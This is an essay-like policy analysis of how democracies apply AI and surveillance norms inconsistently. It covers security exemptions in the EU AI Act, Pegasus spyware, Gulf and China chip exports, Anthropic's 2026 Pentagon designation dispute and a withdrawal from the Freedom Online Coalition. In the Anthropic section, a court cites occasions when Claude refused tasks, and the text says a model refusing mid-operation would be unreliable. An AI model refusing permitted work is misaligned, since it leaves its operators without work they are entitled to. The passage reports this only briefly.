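The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act exempted only military systems. The member states' governments added an exemption for national security the following year, and journalists who obtained records of the negotiations reported in 2025 that France had led the push. The final Act does not apply to AI used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, regardless of the type of entity". The exemption therefore covers a private contractor that analyses data for an intelligence service.

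The governments had a legal argument, since the EU's founding treaty makes national security "the sole responsibility of each Member State". The word "exclusively" also limits the exemption, so a system that an intelligence service shares with ordinary police must still comply. But the Act doesn't define national security, so each government initially decides what counts. The EU's highest court has ruled that merely invoking national security does not free a government from EU law. That case was about phone and internet records, and it is unclear how far the reasoning would apply to an exemption that legislators deliberately wrote into the AI Act.

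The Council of Europe's convention on AI has a wider exemption. Its parties need not apply the convention to activities "related to the protection of [their] national security interests", though those activities must still be consistent with international law, including human rights law, and respect democratic institutions. The convention does not cover national defence at all.

It is hard to say who asked for the treaty's security exclusion. The drafting group met without the civil-society organisations that had attended earlier sessions, at the request of the United States, which took part as an observer. The best-known US demand was to limit the treaty to public bodies. The compromise lets each party choose between applying the treaty's duties to companies and taking "other appropriate measures". The EU had little reason to object to the security exclusion, because it was writing a similar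 one into its own law. The other negotiators accepted a weaker text partly to bring the United States in. More than two years later, the United States has signed the treaty but not ratified it.

Both exemptions make the norm less useful elsewhere. A government that regards its critics as a security threat can copy the European wording, and European diplomats will find it awkward to object. The exemptions are not breaches, since both were in the text before anyone had to obey it. Intelligence services also remain subject to some law, because every EU country belongs to the European Convention on Human Rights, whose court has ruled against bulk surveillance programmes that lacked proper safeguards.

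### Spyware

Liberal governments have breached these norms more plainly with commercial spyware, which lets a customer take over a phone and read its contents. The best-known product is Pegasus, which the Israeli company NSO Group exports under licences from Israel's defence ministry. Researchers have found traces of it on the phones of journalists and opposition politicians in Hungary, Poland and Spain, all EU members. After Poland changed governments, its justice minister reported that the authorities had used Pegasus against 578 people between 2017 and 2022. Some of those operations may have been legitimate, but the targets included the head of the opposition's 2019 election campaign. Greece had a similar scandal over another product, Predator, and admitted licensing its export to Madagascar.

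The United States has both restricted commercial spyware and bought it. The FBI bought a licence for Pegasus, though it says it only tested the software. The government put NSO, the maker of Pegasus, on an export blacklist in 2021, and in 2023 President Biden barred agencies from using spyware that threatened American security or that foreign governments had misused. In 2025 the US immigration enforcement agency revived a $2 million contract with Paragon, another spyware maker, months after WhatsApp said that Paragon's customers had targeted about 90 of its users, including journalists. Biden's order does not forbid all spyware, so the contract does not necessarily breach it, but the contract does make it harder for Washington to persuade other governments to stop buying spyware.

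Poland's example also shows an advantage of democracy. Voters removed the government, and its successor published the number of people targeted with Pegasus. Activists in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) have also found Pegasus on their phones, but citizens there cannot vote out their governments.

### Chips for the Gulf and for China

In 2019 the US Commerce Department blacklisted Chinese makers of surveillance technology, including Hikvision and SenseTime, for their part in the repression of Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. Washington has been much less willing to withhold technology on human rights grounds in the Gulf.

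In January 2025 the Biden administration capped the number of advanced AI chips that most countries, including Saudi Arabia and the UAE, could import. The Trump administration scrapped the rule in May, the same week the president toured the Gulf and announced plans for a vast AI campus in Abu Dhabi. In November the administration approved the sale of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips, or their equivalent, to each of two state-backed companies, G42 in the UAE and Humain in Saudi Arabia.

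The approvals came with security and reporting conditions meant mainly to keep the chips away from China. These conditions do little for people like Ahmed Mansoor, an Emirati human-rights campaigner who was an early target of Pegasus and has been in prison since 2017. Washington is applying a norm to an adversary that it waives for its partners. American officials can argue that the Gulf states would otherwise buy from China's Huawei, and that data centres full of American equipment give Washington some influence over how their owners behave. But that argument is weaker because Washington is not using this influence to help Mansoor.

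US policy on chip sales to China has changed direction several times. The Trump administration stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025, allowed them again in July, and in August announced that the government would take 15% of the revenue. In December Trump said China could have the more powerful H200 in return for 25%, and a rule in January 2026 allowed case-by-case licences. In November 2026 the administration tightened its limits again.

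The security argument for selling Nvidia chips to China was that Chinese developers who rely on them are slower to build their own industry. But if a chip is too dangerous to sell, giving the US government a share of the price doesn't make it safer. The payments also support Beijing's claim that the export controls are a bargaining tool, which makes the controls less effective at encouraging better conduct.

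### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*. The company's terms for Claude Gov, a version of its model for government customers, ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Mondaq's *Anthropic Prevails On Claims In The Northern District Of California* reports that from autumn 2025 the Pentagon insisted on being allowed "all lawful uses". In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to label the company a supply chain risk or to compel it to supply the model under the Defense Production Act. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused. The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth ordered the supply chain risk designation.

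The Pentagon used two different laws, and Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts.

| | California district court | Federal appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | 27 August 2026, for Anthropic | 25 September 2026, for the Pentagon by 2 to 1 |
| Main reasoning | The government was retaliating against a critic | The law asks what a supplier does, whatever its motives |
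| Effect | Designation void | Designation stands; contractors may not use Claude in Pentagon work |

The California judge, Rita Lin, found that the government first justified its action by claiming that Anthropic had backdoor access to its models after delivery, then abandoned the claim. National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026) quotes the government's concession that Claude was "no riskier" than any other opaque AI model. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the Washington court's majority had "no reason to doubt" the company's noble intentions but did not think they mattered. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the judges considered it enough that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory push updates to it. They also cited occasions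 when Claude had refused tasks, although Anthropic had since fixed those problems.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably agree to a rehearing, because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive. Until it does, the designation remains in force. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* notes that the ruling may let the government use a law associated with hostile suppliers against any American company whose restrictions get in its way.

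The Pentagon has a democratic argument, because elected officials, unlike a software company, answer to voters for how the armed forces fight. Amodei accepts that the military must make operational decisions, and says his exceptions concern only "high-level usage areas". But allowing "all lawful uses" offers no more protection than the law does. American law has long let agencies buy personal data from brokers without a warrant, and no statute forbids fully autonomous weapons.

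None of this proves that the Pentagon intends to take people out of decisions to kill. But in November, while the Treasury secretary was seeking Chinese cooperation on human control of AI, government lawyers were defending penalties on a supplier, Anthropic, for trying to write something similar into a contract. Other suppliers will have noticed the penalties.

### Leaving the Freedom Online Coalition

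The United States helped found the Freedom Online Coalition in 2011. On 7 January 2026 Trump ordered the country's withdrawal from 66 international organisations, including the coalition (Federal Register, 2026). The coalition says it received formal notice on 10 February, regrets the decision and remains open to American re-engagement. The list also included the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise, a European centre that studies hybrid threats, and two bodies that support democratic institutions, International IDEA and the Venice Commission.

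TechRadar's *US withdraws from internet freedom bodies it deems "wasteful, ineffective and harmful"* quotes Secretary of State Marco Rubio's complaint that such groups "actively seek to constrain American sovereignty". Governments that resist democracy promotion have invoked the same norm of sovereignty for decades. The United States is not being hypocritical by leaving openly, since it no longer claims to be bound by the commitments of the internet freedom coalition it left. Komaitis (2026), in *Trump Ends America’s Leadership on Internet Freedom*, still considers the withdrawal a strategic loss because he knows of no other alliance explicitly committed to human rights online.

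### What opponents gain from inconsistency

A government accused of abuse can reply that its accuser has done the same. In 2021, political scientists tested how well this "whataboutism" works on the American public by giving 2,452 adults two invented news stories set in 2027. In one, a foreign country mistreated refugees, and in the other it secretly paid for a candidate's campaign in France. The country was Russia, Turkey or Germany, chosen at random. The United States criticised the country and threatened to punish it. The country then declined to comment, denied the charge, or accused the United States of double standards. When the country made that accusation, the story added that independent fact-checkers had confirmed what it said about American conduct.

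| American misdeed in the reply | Change in approval of the US response | Change in support for sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Similar and recent | −18 points | −10 points |
| Similar but decades old | −13 points | −9 points |
| Unrelated (torture of terrorism suspects) | −7 points | No clear change |

All changes are relative to a "no comment" response. To the researchers' surprise, the reply worked about as well for Russia as for Germany. It worked mainly by making people doubt that the American criticism was sincere. That doubt accounted for nearly a third of the lost approval, while the belief that the two countries were morally equivalent accounted for only about 5%.

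A second experiment, with 3,200 people in 2022, tested replies from an American spokesperson. On election interference, none of the replies made a measurable difference. On refugees, admitting fault and describing reforms recovered 11 points of approval, and pointing to America's wider record of helping refugees recovered eight, but dismissing the charge as a distraction did not help.

These effects are substantial for a sentence or two of text, but the fact-checkers' endorsement probably made them larger than they would be in a real dispute. The participants were also all American, so the experiments did not cover people in countries that have not yet chosen a side, who are the more important audience for AI norms. *Strategies of Contestation*, which describes a separate survey experiment on torture, trade and chemical weapons, adds that a government's choice of reply depends partly on what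 its own supporters want from foreign policy.

Inconsistency also divides coalitions, because partners must either defend conduct they dislike or criticise a friend in public. Drezner's *Hypocrisy and Cynicism in World Politics* gives an example from the war in Ukraine. The United States asked other states to defend the rule against taking territory by force. But under Trump it had contradicted Security Council resolutions on that subject that it had previously supported, and Biden did not reverse those decisions. This gave governments that wanted to stay out of the war an excuse to do so.

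Finally, inconsistency makes it harder to recruit new countries to a norm. Suppose Kenya is considering a rule that requires police to get a judge's approval before using facial recognition. If the rule's European sponsors can suspend it whenever they invoke national security, Kenya can ask for the same exemption, which would weaken the rule, or for money or computing power in return for accepting the rule without an exemption. It can also reasonably wonder whether the sponsors will still follow the rule in five years.

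### Why some hypocrisy can support a norm

A liberal power that always followed the norms it promotes would also face problems. Finnemore (2008), in *Legitimacy, Hypocrisy, and the Social Structure of Unipolarity*, argues that hypocrisy reduces respect for a dominant state and for the values it proclaims, but that "judicious hypocrisy" also lets the state pursue its interests without giving up its ideals. Farrell and Finnemore, in *Hypocrisy is a Useful Tool in Foreign Affairs*, argue that it would be unworkable and probably dangerous for the United States to refuse to work with every leader whose country did bad things.

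Crooked Timber's *Hypocrisy (Is The Greatest Luxury)* (2013) excerpts an essay arguing that hypocrisy is central to America's ability to get others to accept its actions as legitimate. According to the essay, American hypocrisy matters more than other countries' because most of the world lives within an order that the United States built. The essay also argues that leaks such as Edward Snowden's, which revealed the extent of American electronic spying, would make the pretence harder to keep up.

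Crooked Timber's *More on US hypocrisy* quotes a critic who objected that the charge of hypocrisy is false if American hacking of military targets really is different from Chinese theft of commercial secrets. The objection is logically fair, and it applies to many of the AI cases too. A court-approved search for a kidnapper is different from a search for protesters, even if both use the same cameras. But in the second experiment, approval did not recover when the spokesperson said that American interference in elections was meant to protect democracy.

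The argument for tolerating some hypocrisy depends on the ideal still having an effect. A government that endorses a norm without following it still gives citizens, courts and allies a commitment to cite against it, as Soviet dissidents did with the human-rights promises their government signed at Helsinki in 1975. Leaving the Freedom Online Coalition has made the United States harder to accuse of hypocrisy, but also harder to hold to the norm, which probably leaves the norm's supporters worse off. I would favour leaving only when the pretence has become so obvious that it discredits the other signatories.

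### The case for putting security first

Defenders of these exceptions say that norms need someone strong enough to protect them. If a democracy restrains itself and its rivals do not, it may lose the power to protect any norm, including the one it was honouring.

This is hard to dispute as a general claim. Where Russia has occupied parts of Ukraine, free elections and independent media have ended, regardless of the norms Ukraine had adopted. But restraints differ greatly in how much they weaken the country that accepts them, and some don't weaken it at all. An army facing Russian jamming would lose something important if it gave up drones that can finish an attack without a pilot, whereas Poland's government gained nothing against Russia by reading an opposition politician's messages.

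The Anthropic dispute is somewhere between the two. The strongest part of the Washington court's reasoning is that a commander cannot rely on a model that may refuse a task in the middle of an operation. But the Pentagon could have bought from another supplier without labelling Anthropic a risk. Former CIA director Leon Panetta and other former security officials told the court that Anthropic's position strengthens America's lead in AI, according to *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* (Foretek, 2026). They were supporting one side in a lawsuit, but their backgrounds suggest that they care about defence.

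The argument also assumes that restraint would be one-sided. This matters much less for domestic surveillance than for weapons. An army's needs depend on its enemy's choices, but Chinese surveillance of people in Xinjiang doesn't increase a French or American agency's need for information about its own citizens.

A democracy that sets a norm aside to stay strong may not use its strength to protect that norm later. Governments rarely give up a power because the emergency has passed, and the terrorism blacklists of 2001 became tools for autocracies that had never shared their original purpose. Voters can correct this through elections, as in Poland, but only if they find out what happened.

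So the defence justifies particular exceptions for activities where restraint would put a country at a disadvantage against an armed rival, but not the exclusion of whatever an agency chooses to call national security.

### Narrower exemptions and independent oversight

An exemption could list activities instead of naming a purpose. It might cover the analysis of foreign military communications and leave everything else under the ordinary rules. Exempt systems could still be subject to requirements that reveal nothing to an enemy, such as testing, keeping logs and naming the official responsible. Security agencies would object that they can't foresee what they will need and that a detailed list would reveal their capabilities to rivals. Legislators could partly address these objections by allowing temporary additions to the list that expire unless legislators approve them.

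Independent overseers can review secret programmes without making them public. In Britain, a senior judge must approve the most intrusive surveillance warrants after a minister has signed them. Similar oversight of AI could let inspectors with security clearance see which systems an intelligence service uses, and on whom. But overseers can lose their independence. In January 2025, Trump removed the three Democratic members of the US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, leaving too few members to do most of its work. Of the two remedies, I would start with the narrower exemption, because a later government can empty an oversight board faster than it can amend a law. But secret programmes would still need an overseer to enforce the exemption's limits.

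Both remedies deal with governments that break their own norms, but neither stops governments from applying those norms selectively. The obvious remedy for that is export law. The EU could forbid its companies to sell abroad the systems it bans at home, and the United States could attach conditions about surveillance, as well as about China, to chip licences for the Gulf. Exporters would lose some sales to less scrupulous competitors. When allies merely have different interests, as the Netherlands and the United States do over ASML, better rules will not help much, and the government that wants the restriction may have to offer something in return.
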